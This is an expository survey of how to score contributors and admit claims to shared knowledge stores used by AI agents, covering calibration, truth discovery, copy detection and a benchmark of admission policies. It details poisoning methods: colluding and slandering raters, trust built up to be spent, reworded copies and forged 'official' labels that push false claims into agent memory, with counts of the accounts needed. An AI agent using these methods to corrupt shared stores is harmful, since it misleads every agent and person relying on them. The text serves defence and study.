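Confidence is calibrated if about 80 percent of the entries with a stated confidence of 0.8 prove true. To test this, a store's operator sorts checked entries into bands of similar confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share that proved true. If only 65 percent of the entries at 0.8 are true, readers should treat 0.8 as 0.65 until the operator fixes the formula.

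The operator needs to check calibration separately for each source, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose two contributors each have 100 entries at a confidence of 0.8, and 96 of the first contributor's entries and 64 of the second's prove true. Together, 160 of the 200 entries are true, or 80 percent, so the store looks perfectly calibrated even though its confidence is too low for the first contributor and too high for the second. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. It is 0.160 if every entry gets 0.8 and 0.134 if the entries get 0.96 or 0.64 according to their source.

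Small samples limit how finely an operator can do this. If the true rate in a band is 0.8, the observed share among 100 checked entries can fall anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.88 by chance. Most contributors will never have 100 entries in one band, so operators will often have to group contributors by type, such as newcomers, automated agents and long-standing members.

The checked entries must also be a fair sample. Suppose 950 of a contributor's 1,000 entries are right. If readers check 40 of the 50 wrong entries because something broke, but only 40 of the right ones, the contributor's measured reliability is 0.50 instead of 0.95. Checking a random selection of entries avoids this, as long as the checkers do not see the contributor's score. The operator should also calculate scores from earlier entries and test them on later ones, since a formula that fits past entries well can still predict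 badly.

### Cairn and its simulated attackers

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, September 2026) presents a more careful design. Its service, Cairn, lets AI agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterward from 0 to 1. Cairn combines the ratings in a Beta model with a uniform prior, and the accumulated evidence loses half its weight every three days. The prior pulls the mean toward 0.5, and Cairn then pulls it further. The final score is a weighted average of the mean and 0.5, in which the mean has weight n / (n + 3) and n is the remaining weight of evidence.

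A newcomer with a single rating of zero has a mean of 1/3 and a final score of 0.458, so one hostile rating does little harm. An agent with nine successes and one failure on the same day scores 0.76. Cairn reports the weight n / (n + 3) alongside the score so that readers can tell an unknown agent from one with a mixed record.

The three-day half-life suits a web service that may break overnight, but it is probably much too short for knowledge contributors. If the agent with nine successes gets no more ratings, its score falls to 0.68 after three days and 0.51 after two weeks. An agent that earns one perfect rating a day never gets above 0.72.

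Chard and colleagues simulated several kinds of dishonest agent, running each experiment 100 times. For agents that were merely unreliable and received honest ratings, the final scores differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average. This comparison tests the scores' calibration, although only in simulation.

Agents that always gave wrong answers were easy to catch if others kept using them. Chard and colleagues measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of these agents caught with the share of flagged agents that were flagged correctly, and has a maximum of 1. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favored partners with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused all partners below a fixed score, because they stopped using the suspects and so got no more evidence about them. A store that hides every entry from low-scoring contributors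 has the same problem, so it should keep checking a few of their entries to confirm or correct their scores.

The camouflaged agents answered correctly for a while and then switched to wrong answers. Cairn detected 95 percent of them within the simulated period. But their bad ratings also faded, so other agents tried them again and Cairn had to detect them again. Each round produces new victims, so the rule that lets ratings decay needs an exception for agents proven hostile.

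Collusion and slander were harder to resist because they corrupt the ratings themselves. Members of a colluding group gave each other perfect ratings and everyone else zero, and Cairn could identify them only while they were a minority. Slanderers, who rated all their peers at zero, did little damage in small numbers, but as they approached half of the population, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly all the honest agents. The Beta model treats the recorded successes and failures as true, so when most of them are false, it produces wrong estimates with high confidence.

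### Trust earned in order to be spent

A contributor with an entirely genuine record can still be hostile. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from rating each other but also from honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through a single large fraud.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a data-compression library found in most Linux systems, is the best-documented case in shared software of a contributor earning trust and then abusing it. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch in October 2021. In 2022, several accounts that were probably fake complained about slow progress and urged Lasse Collin, who maintained the project as an unpaid hobby, to hand over responsibility.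 By December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in February and March 2024 he published two releases with a hidden backdoor. On systems that loaded the library into their remote-login server, it let the attacker run commands without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor on March 28 while investigating why logins were using so much processing power.

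The early contributions would have passed almost any check. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in the first of them. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found that only eight of the attacker's commits (recorded changes to the code) were malicious, all from 2024. Suppose a contributor makes 200 sound changes and then eight malicious ones. Just before the attack, the Beta mean is 0.995 and the Wilson bound is 0.98. Even after investigators find all eight, the Beta mean is 0.96. These scores are correct for average entries, but the attacker chose which entries to falsify.

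A contributor's behavior can give some warning of an attack. In *Beneath the Mask*, Nealon (2025) searched the records of XZ Utils and similar projects for newcomers who had approved their own changes without anyone else's review. Jia Tan, the XZ Utils attacker, first did so ten months after writing a first commit, and did it 24 times in all. Among 1,996 contributors, the final search returned only Jia Tan and three people who appeared to be legitimate. A person could check a list that short, but Nealon designed the search after the attack, and a future attacker could evade it by waiting longer before approving their own changes.

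Limiting what a contributor can gain from a good record is more dependable. Jøsang and Ismail give more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that a seller cannot build a reputation from trivial ones. This would have slowed Jia Tan, whose work was mostly documentation and translation, according to Przymus and Durieux. They also recommend crediting tools for the automated changes they make, because language models could make a convincing record much easier to build.

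A second person should review everyone's entries, as in cq, where reputation does not reduce scrutiny. Reviewers can still miss problems. One of Jia Tan's changes disabled a security feature with a tiny typing error, and the record lists Collin as the person who committed it. Reviewers also need to see what users will receive. Jia Tan put the script that activated the backdoor in the hand-made release package but not in the public source code. Przymus and Durieux therefore stress reproducible builds, which let anyone check that a package matches its source.

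Gradual release also helped. Freund found the backdoor 33 days after the first compromised version appeared, when such versions had reached only test editions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems. However good a contributor's record is, a shared knowledge base can likewise offer entries that could cause serious harm first to readers who can undo a mistake. It can then wait for their results before anyone acts on the entries where a mistake would be permanent.

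## Scoring contributors when no answer key exists

Nobody checks most entries in a shared knowledge base, so most contributors have no record of right and wrong answers. But contributors often answer the same questions, and the pattern of agreement among them is some evidence of who is reliable. Methods that use this pattern are called truth discovery. They treat contributors as reliable if their claims are true, and claims as true if reliable contributors make them. These definitions are circular, so the methods start from a guess and improve it in rounds.

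### Two rounds of truth discovery

The simplest version provisionally treats the majority answer to each question as true, scores contributors by how often they agree with these answers, and retakes the vote with weights based on those scores. It repeats the last two steps until the answers stop changing. In the table, five contributors answer six yes-or-no questions. The scores are Beta means, with agreement counted as correctness.

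| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Cara | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Dan | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Eve | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| First vote | yes | no | yes | yes | no | **no** | | |
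| Second vote | yes | no | yes | yes | no | **yes** | | |

In the first vote, "no" wins question 6 by three to two. Ana and Ben agree with five of the six provisional answers, so they get log-odds weights of 1.10 each, while Cara and Dan get 0.51 each and Eve gets 0. In the second vote, "yes" wins question 6 by 2.20 to 1.02, with a confidence of 0.76. The changed answer raises Ana's and Ben's scores and lowers the others'. A third vote, with Eve's negative weight set to zero, raises the confidence in "yes" to 0.98, even though only two of the five contributors support it and nobody has supplied new evidence.

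That is a good result if Ana and Ben are careful and the other three are not. But Ana and Ben gave identical answers throughout, so they could also be two accounts run by one poisoner, who answered five easy questions correctly to win the sixth. The method assumes that contributors err independently, so it treats constant agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard statistical model in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, originally for errors in patient records. The model replaces each contributor's single score with a table of the probability of each possible answer given each possible truth. Eve says "no" whatever the truth is, so her answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about it.

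The probability that the true answer to a question is k is then proportional to the overall frequency of k, multiplied by each contributor's probability of giving the answer they gave if k is true. The method alternates between calculating these probabilities and re-estimating the tables. It doesn't round the probabilities between steps, so a "yes" at 0.76 counts as 0.76 of a yes when it re-scores the contributors. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

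The method always finds estimates that fit the contributors' answers, but those estimates may be wrong. Reversing every estimated true answer and swapping the two rows of every contributor's table leaves the fit unchanged. The contributors' answers alone therefore cannot show whether Ana is right about all six questions or wrong about all six. Starting from the majority vote selects the first possibility, which assumes that most contributors are right more often than not.

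### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and other Google researchers applied truth discovery to the web. They used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn the text of web pages into three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The extractors introduced far more errors than the pages contained. A method that doesn't separate these two sources of error will lower an accurate page's score when an extractor misreads it.

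Dong and colleagues give an example with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two do not mention it. The extractors report USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times, so counting reports produces a tie. Dong and colleagues first estimate what each page states, giving more weight to extractors that seldom report things a page does not contain. This correctly identifies the four pages that say USA and the two that say Kenya. They then estimate which answer is true. Assuming that every page is right 60 percent of the time and that there are ten possible wrong answers, USA has a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004.

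The result is lopsided because the model assumes errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, so two pages should rarely make the same mistake. That assumption fails when pages repeat a popular rumor. A page's trust score is the average probability that its facts are true, with each fact weighted by the probability that the page really states it.

Dong and colleagues ran the method on 2.8 billion extracted facts and obtained scores for 119 million pages. They measured the average squared error of the estimated probabilities against known answers, taken partly from Freebase, a collaboratively built database of facts. They also tried setting the initial trust scores from these answers instead of giving every source the same default.

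| Error (lower is better) | Default initial scores | Initial scores from known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and source errors mixed | 0.131 | 0.063 |
| Extraction and source errors separated | 0.105 | 0.054 |

Separating the two kinds of error helped, but outside information helped much more, roughly halving the error in both rows. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of outside information somewhat, because it used the same answers for the initial scores and the grading.

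The scores also differed from popularity. Of 15 gossip websites, 14 ranked in the top 15 percent by PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site, but all 15 fell in the bottom half for trust. The researchers also manually checked 100 random websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the rest failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films were in Hindi. A poisoner could pad a record with such facts. Sites that copy from other sites remained an unsolved problem at this scale.

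### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

Contributors can also score one another. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method for file-sharing networks, where hostile participants (peers) answered requests with fake files. Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces negative totals with zero. It then divides each total by the sum of them all, so that the trust it assigns to other peers adds up to one.

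A peer's global trust is the sum of the trust that others give it, weighted by their own global trust. This is circular again, and the algorithm again solves it by repetition. With c(i, j) for the share of its trust that peer i gives to peer j, the update is

t(j) = (1 − a) × [t(1)c(1, j) + t(2)c(2, j) + …] + a × p(j).

The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and p(j) is peer j's share of that fraction.

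The anchor limits how much trust a colluding group can collect. Suppose the group's members rate only each other, none of them is pre-trusted, and honest peers give the group a share x of their trust. The group's total trust T then satisfies T = (1 − a) × (T + x(1 − T)). If x is 1 percent and there is no anchor, the group ends up with all the trust in the network, because trust flows into the group and never out. With a = 0.1, it ends up with 8 percent. If x is 5 percent, the group gets 31 percent even with the anchor.

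In the simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, a colluding group made up 40 percent of the peers and always sent fake files. About 87 percent of downloads were fake when peers chose sources at random, and about 10 percent were fake when they used EigenTrust. Honest peers sent some of that 10 percent by mistake.

Attackers did better when they earned some trust by sending real files. In a network where 20 of 73 peers were hostile, they did the most damage by sending real files half the time, which made 28 percent of all downloads fake. A more efficient attack used spies, who sent only real files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who sent fakes. For 500 real files, this attack got about 5,000 fakes downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when every hostile peer sent both real and fake files. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues later confirmed that EigenTrust performs poorly against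 an attack by two different kinds of malicious peer. EigenTrust assumes that peers who supply good files also give honest ratings, but spies give dishonest ones.

EigenTrust also gives no protection against a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred files. Such a peer resembles a knowledge base contributor who submits one dangerous entry among many good ones. EigenTrust's scores are relative shares, not probabilities, so a reader cannot put them into the log-odds formula.

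### Deliberative Curation

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) combines Beta scores and EigenTrust in a protocol for AI agents that vote on which entries to accept. An agent's voting weight is an average of the two scores, kept between a fixed minimum and maximum, and newcomers get the minimum. Votes stay hidden until voting closes.

Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types. Honest agents voted according to an entry's true quality, lazy ones approved everything, and sycophants copied the voter with the highest reputation. The other four types were malicious agents, broken agents, strategic agents, and agents that built up trust to exploit it. Each run had 1,000 entries, half of them good, with five reviewers per entry. The table gives the share of accepted entries that were good, averaged over 30 runs.

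| | 40% honest, 10% malicious | 25% honest, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| Majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Protocol without reputation weights | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Protocol without hidden votes | 0.744 | 0.721 |

Reputation weights added 3 percentage points in the milder scenario and 7 in the harsher one. Hiding the votes added more than 8 in both, although that gain depends on how many sycophants the simulation includes. Even the full protocol accepted nearly one in five substandard entries.

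The simulated agents gained reputation by voting with the weighted majority, whether or not the majority was right. Johnson admits that the argument that honest agents do better is circular, because it assumes they already hold most of the voting weight. The protocol still worked with only 25 percent honest agents, probably because the other 75 percent behaved in six different ways and did not all push the same false entries.

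Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the program in which users of X write and rate corrections to posts. The protocol matched the program's verdicts more often than majority vote did on notes with 5 to 15 ratings (99.5 against 98.0 percent) and less often on notes with more than 200 (95.0 against 98.2 percent). Reputation weights may therefore be most useful where few people vote. But the program derives its verdicts from users' ratings, so this test measures agreement with another consensus, not with the truth.

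### When the majority colludes

Suppose that one party controls three of five contributors. These three answer four of six questions correctly and agree on a false answer to each of the other two, while the two honest contributors answer all six correctly. The colluders' answers win every question in the first vote, so the colluders score 0.88 and the honest pair score 0.63. The second vote gives each false answer a confidence of 0.99. The honest pair scored lower because they correctly answered the two questions on which readers most needed them.

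### Scoring sources by agreement with one's own beliefs

A reader working alone can make the same mistake. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) distinguish outcome-based scoring, which compares a source's claims with what turned out to be true, from belief-based scoring, which compares them with what the reader currently believes. Belief-based scoring seems reasonable, since most people would lose trust in someone who told them the Earth is flat.

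In a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, every report changes both the reader's belief and their trust in the source. If the reader gives a claim probability P and the source affirms it, the reader reweights each possible reliability r of the source by rP + (1 − r)(1 − P). Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure of a false claim and initially trusts a source at 0.67 (a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1). The source then makes five separate observations and correctly reports each time that the claim is false.

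| Correct report | Trust before the report | Belief in the false claim afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The first two reports weaken the false belief, but they also push trust below 0.5. From then on the reader treats the source as more likely wrong than right, so each further correct report strengthens the false belief. This happens because the reader updates belief and trust separately. A reader who calculated them jointly would see that five consistent reports fit a reliable source much better than an unreliable one, and would end at 0.60 instead of 0.92.

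In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to compare strategies for judging the quality of evidence, and found conditions in which none helps. In the runs von Sydow and colleagues describe, isolated agents began with a trust of 0.66 and received ten pieces of evidence. Agents that adjusted their trust by Olsson's formula did about as well as those that never did, and slightly worse when the source was right more often than not. They did somewhat better if they began with accurate prior probabilities, but errors often remained large.

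The 2019 paper added networks of 50 agents that told each other their beliefs. Agents that adjusted their trust approached the truth faster at first. But when the evidence was right 66 percent of the time, agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some groups of agents that adjusted their trust had split into camps with stable opposing beliefs.

Such splits can arise even when everyone is honest and shares all their evidence. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models 2 to 20 agents who choose between an action that succeeds half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Those who favor the new action test it, and everyone sees all the results. But agents trust each other's results less the further apart their beliefs are. If d is the distance between two agents' beliefs and m is a mistrust multiplier, each agent moves only a fraction 1 − m × d as far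 as they would if the other's data were their own, and not at all once m × d reaches 1. This is the same as mixing toward a prior with a trust of 1 − m × d.

Small differences can then grow. In one example, two agents start with confidence of 0.6 and 0.3 in a new action, and the first obtains results in its favor. Both become more confident, but they move to 0.88 and 0.45, so the gap widens and the second agent discounts the next results more heavily. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the runs ended in a permanent split, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the error, though these shares depend on the settings chosen. Higher mistrust left more agents with the false belief. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several beliefs, so that disagreement on one subject reduces trust on the others.

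Permanent splits arose only when m was above 1, where agents with sufficiently different beliefs ignored each other completely. At m = 1 everyone eventually agreed, though it took two to three times as long as with no mistrust. A store that lowers trust because of disagreement should therefore never lower it to zero for that reason alone.

### Breaking the circle

An anchor has to be information that the contributors under evaluation did not supply and cannot change. EigenTrust uses pre-trusted peers, and Knowledge-Based Trust uses known answers. For many technical entries, the best anchor is a direct test, such as calling the service and reading the reply.

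Whether a test stops the colluders depends on how the store uses the result. Suppose an operator tests one of the two false answers from the three colluders. If the operator corrects that answer and rescores everyone on all six questions, the colluders and the honest pair both score 0.75, and the other false answer still wins with a confidence of 0.75. If the operator scores contributors only on the tested question, the colluders fall to 0.33 and the honest pair rise to 0.67. With the colluders' negative weights set to zero, the true answer to the other question then wins with a confidence of 0.80. A single test gives only rough scores, but if agreement on untested questions also counts, the colluders' agreement with each other can outweigh the test result.

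Anchors can fail too. One pre-trusted peer who belongs to the colluding group undermines EigenTrust, and a mistake in Freebase would have counted against every website that had the fact right. Operators learn the most about who is reliable by testing disputed entries, but they should also test some at random to catch false entries that nobody contradicts. If one entry in 100 is false, an operator needs about 300 random tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

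## Copied claims that look like independent agreement

Testing entries takes work, so many stores rely on agreement between contributors instead. Suppose a contributor who is right 80 percent of the time posts a yes-or-no claim, which raises an even prior to 0.8. Four agents then copy the claim without checking it. They would have copied it whether it was true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the confidence should stay at 0.8. A reader who mistakes the five entries for independent observations multiplies the odds by 4 five times and gets 0.999.

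To avoid this mistake, a reader needs to know which entries derive from which others. People seem to pay little attention to this. *The Illusion of Consensus* describes four experiments in which participants were as confident in conclusions drawn from a false consensus as in those drawn from independent primary sources. AI agents have a similar weakness. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a majority vote or a judge decided the outcome.

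### Shared models and shared mistakes

Agents can also make the same mistake without copying, because they run on the same model or on similar ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts k judges with an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

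k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As k grows, the result approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges of this kind would count for fewer than three independent ones.

A majority vote of such models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as checks on each other. Counting organisations, as proposed for cq, would miss this problem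 because agents at different companies may run on the same model. A store could also record which model wrote or confirmed each entry.

### Inferring copying from shared errors

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a way to detect copying when nobody has recorded where each claim came from. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful contributors will often give the same right answer independently but will seldom make the same mistake. Shared errors are therefore much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers.

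The method compares two contributors question by question and updates the odds that one copies from the other. Here e is the error rate, n is the number of possible wrong answers, and c is the share of a copier's answers that come from the other contributor. The last column uses e = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the settings Dong and colleagues used for real data.

| The two contributors give | The odds of copying are multiplied by | Value |
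|---|---|---|
| the same right answer | (1 − e + ce) / (1 − e) | 1.2 |
| the same wrong answer | cn / e + 1 − c | 400 |
| different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

If the prior probability of copying is 0.2, a single shared error raises it to 0.99, while ten shared correct answers raise it only to 0.61. A shared error is much weaker evidence of copying when few wrong answers are possible. If only one is possible, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4. The method is therefore better suited to timeouts and version numbers, which have many possible wrong values, than to yes-or-no claims.

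A probable copier then keeps only a small part of its vote, since copiers may supply or check some answers themselves. If a contributor copies from another with probability P, its vote counts for 1 − c × P, and the discount applies again for each further contributor it may have copied from. With c = 0.8, a contributor that is certain to be a copier keeps 0.2 of a vote. If three contributors agree and each pair has a 0.4 probability of copying, their votes total 1 + 0.68 + 0.68² ≈ 2.14 instead of 3.

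Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copied from the third and added some errors. These three outvote the other two on three of the scientists. For Alon Halevy, two sources list Google, which is correct, and three list UW. After the discount, Google has 1.85 votes and UW has 1.25.

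Like other truth discovery methods, this one works in rounds, alternating between detecting copiers and identifying wrong answers. Dong and colleagues stress that the method must account for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a widely copied false answer wins the first vote, and the sources that copied it then appear to share a correct answer.

They tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71 percent. Weighting bookstores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79 percent, discounting copiers raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent. Being copied was not a sign of quality, since a majority vote among the ten most copied bookstores was right for only 58 percent. In a simulation where four in five sources were copiers, weighting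 by accuracy without detecting copies did worse than a plain majority vote, because it gave copiers more weight for agreeing with each other.

The method also stops crude poisoning. In a simulated pool of 25 other sources, five of them independent, even 1,000 accounts that copied every answer from one leader could not establish one false answer. But six accounts were enough when they copied only half of their answers and picked the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough when the leader was otherwise always right and the others copied 80 percent of their answers. Establishing five false answers this way took more than 700 accounts, but a poisoner may need only one false answer.

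### When unanimity becomes suspicious

Copy detection needs a history of answers to compare. Without one, a reader can still allow for the chance that all the agreeing contributors belong to one party. Suppose contributors are independently right 90 percent of the time, but with probability 0.01 one party controls them all and has them assert the claim whether or not it is true. If n contributors unanimously assert the claim, they multiply its odds by

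(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01).

The last two columns start from even odds on the claim.

| Unanimous reports | Odds multiplier if surely independent | Odds multiplier with a 0.01 chance of control | Confidence in the claim | Probability of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

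Fifty independent contributors of this quality would all be right on only about one claim in 200. Unanimity among fifty is therefore better explained by a single controller, and it gives the reader almost no evidence about the claim. Confidence peaks at 0.985 with three reports, so unanimous reports alone can never satisfy a reader who requires 0.99.

The result is sensitive to the assumed probability of control. If that probability is 0.1, unanimous reports never raise a prior of 0.5 above 0.88, and 0.1 is hardly pessimistic for a store where one party can open many accounts.

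A dissenting report can strengthen the case for a claim. If nine contributors say yes and one says no, then under this model the dissent rules out a party that controls all ten and makes them agree, and the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 43 million. That figure is not reassuring in an open store, because a poisoner who knows the rule can have one account disagree or control nine accounts instead of ten.

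Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated the same effect for police line-ups. They used experiments in which witnesses identified a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time, and assumed that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also assumed that 1 percent of line-ups are so biased that 90 percent of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

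The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this result. If its judges unanimously found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues conclude that a decision rule requiring a minimum level of agreement may also need a maximum. In a knowledge base, a suspiciously large unanimous group could trigger a check of the entries' lineage.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

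*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tests how such rules perform when AI agents write to a shared store. Its Correlated Promotion Benchmark runs teams of six agents for six rounds. In each round, the agents read their assigned documents and the store's current contents, then propose one-sentence claims. A policy decides whether to admit each claim to the store, where every agent can retrieve it from the next round on. After the last round, a separate reader answers a question using only the store. The facts are invented, such as who heads the Croften county board, so Li and colleagues know which claims are true and which documents are copies.

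They ran eight policies on 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. At the extremes, one policy admits every claim and another admits none. The majority vote admits a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. Another policy has a language model judge each claim. The source-type gate requires recent support from a document labeled as authoritative, such as an official register, and no contradiction.

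The other three policies check for independent support. The first merges nearly identical texts and requires at least two separate sources among those that remain. The second uses the copy detection of Dong and colleagues. The third, proposed by Qi, Xu and Li (2026) in *When Not to Write Memory*, sends every claim with correlated support to human review.

The table gives the range across the four models. False adoption is the share of scenarios in which the reader asserted a false answer. The last column gives how often the reader answered correctly in scenarios that contained a correct answer.

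| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False adoption | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32–0.47 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Majority vote | 0.11–1.00 | 0.10–0.96 | 0.34–0.45 | 0.62–0.77 |
| Language-model judge | 0.33–1.00 | 0.32–1.00 | 0.19–0.45 | 0.40–0.78 |
| Source-type gate | 0.12–0.16 | 0.13–0.48 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Three independence rules | 0.12–0.33 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.11–0.18 | 0.13–0.17 |

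The source-type gate did best, with false adoption of 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.22 to 0.47 for the other policies under which the reader still gave mostly correct answers. (With Claude as both agents and judge, false adoption was 0.19, but only 40 percent of answers were correct.) The gate's readers were right 90 percent of the time in scenarios where an authoritative document eventually confirmed the truth, and never in scenarios without one.

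The majority vote on Llama shows why a high rejection rate can be misleading. The vote rejected 89 percent of false claims, but the Llama agents restated the same falsehoods so often that some versions got through. One accepted version is enough to put a falsehood in the store, so false adoption was still 0.45.

The independence rules rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones. In the 60 basic scenarios they admitted nothing, probably because each claim usually cited only the one document its agent had seen. Everything they admitted came from 40 scenarios that gave one agent two documents. The second document was a copy of a false claim in 30 of these and an independent restatement of a true one in only ten, so the size of the gap partly reflects the mix of tests. Li and colleagues note that they have shown that these rules refuse copies, but not that the rules admit genuine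 corroboration.

### Reworded copies and perfect lineage

The 30 scenarios with false copies came in three versions. In the first, the second document repeated the false claim word for word. In the second, it reworded the claim and was labeled as ordinary web text. In the third, the reworded copy was labeled as an official register. The table shows false adoption, averaged over the models.

| Policy | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labeled authoritative |
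|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Majority vote | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Language-model judge | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Source-type gate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Two separate sources | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Copy detection | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Review of correlated support | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Grouping by meaning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Perfect lineage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

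All three independence rules caught exact copies but missed most reworded ones, because they relied on the same test of textual similarity. A language model can easily reword a claim, so in practice this test stops only careless copying. The gate rejected web text but never detected copying, and once the copy had an authoritative label, false adoption rose from 0 to 0.70. Labels offer no protection if a poisoner can write them, which is a reason to base trust on the channel through which an entry arrived.

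The last two rows are diagnostic tests that ran only on Qwen and Claude. Grouping by meaning merges two texts if a language model classifies each as implying the other, and it caught most reworded copies. Perfect lineage gives the two-source rule the true record of what was copied from what, which no working system would have. With that record, the rule rejected every copy, whether the claim was true or false. When the second document was an independent restatement, the rule admitted 95 percent of false claims and 90 percent of true ones. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and even a perfect record of copying doesn't show how reliable each source is.

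Requiring two sources makes a store reject true claims along with their copies. A store that grades its entries could instead ignore the copies and keep the original claim, with a grade of 0.8 in the example of the four copying agents.

Policies could also use their information better. In a separate part of the benchmark with 400 fixed cases, the best hand-written rule chose the right action 37 percent of the time. Two statistical models, trained on other cases with the same kinds of features, reached about 65 percent. The models require all the evidence about a case at once, which a live store seldom has.

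Li and colleagues tested each combination of model and copy type on only ten scenarios, and they report their live results without significance tests. They also caution that fictional scenarios show how the policies behave, but not how often such failures occur in real stores.

### Readers with one false entry in front of them

Across all policies, the benchmark includes 553 cases in which the reader saw exactly one false claim and no true one. The reader asserted the false claim in 97 to 99 percent of them, depending on the model. The instructions made this likely, since they described the store as a memory of vetted beliefs and required the reader to use nothing else. The figure therefore applies to readers with no other source and no warning, and is little evidence of how readers who can check would behave.

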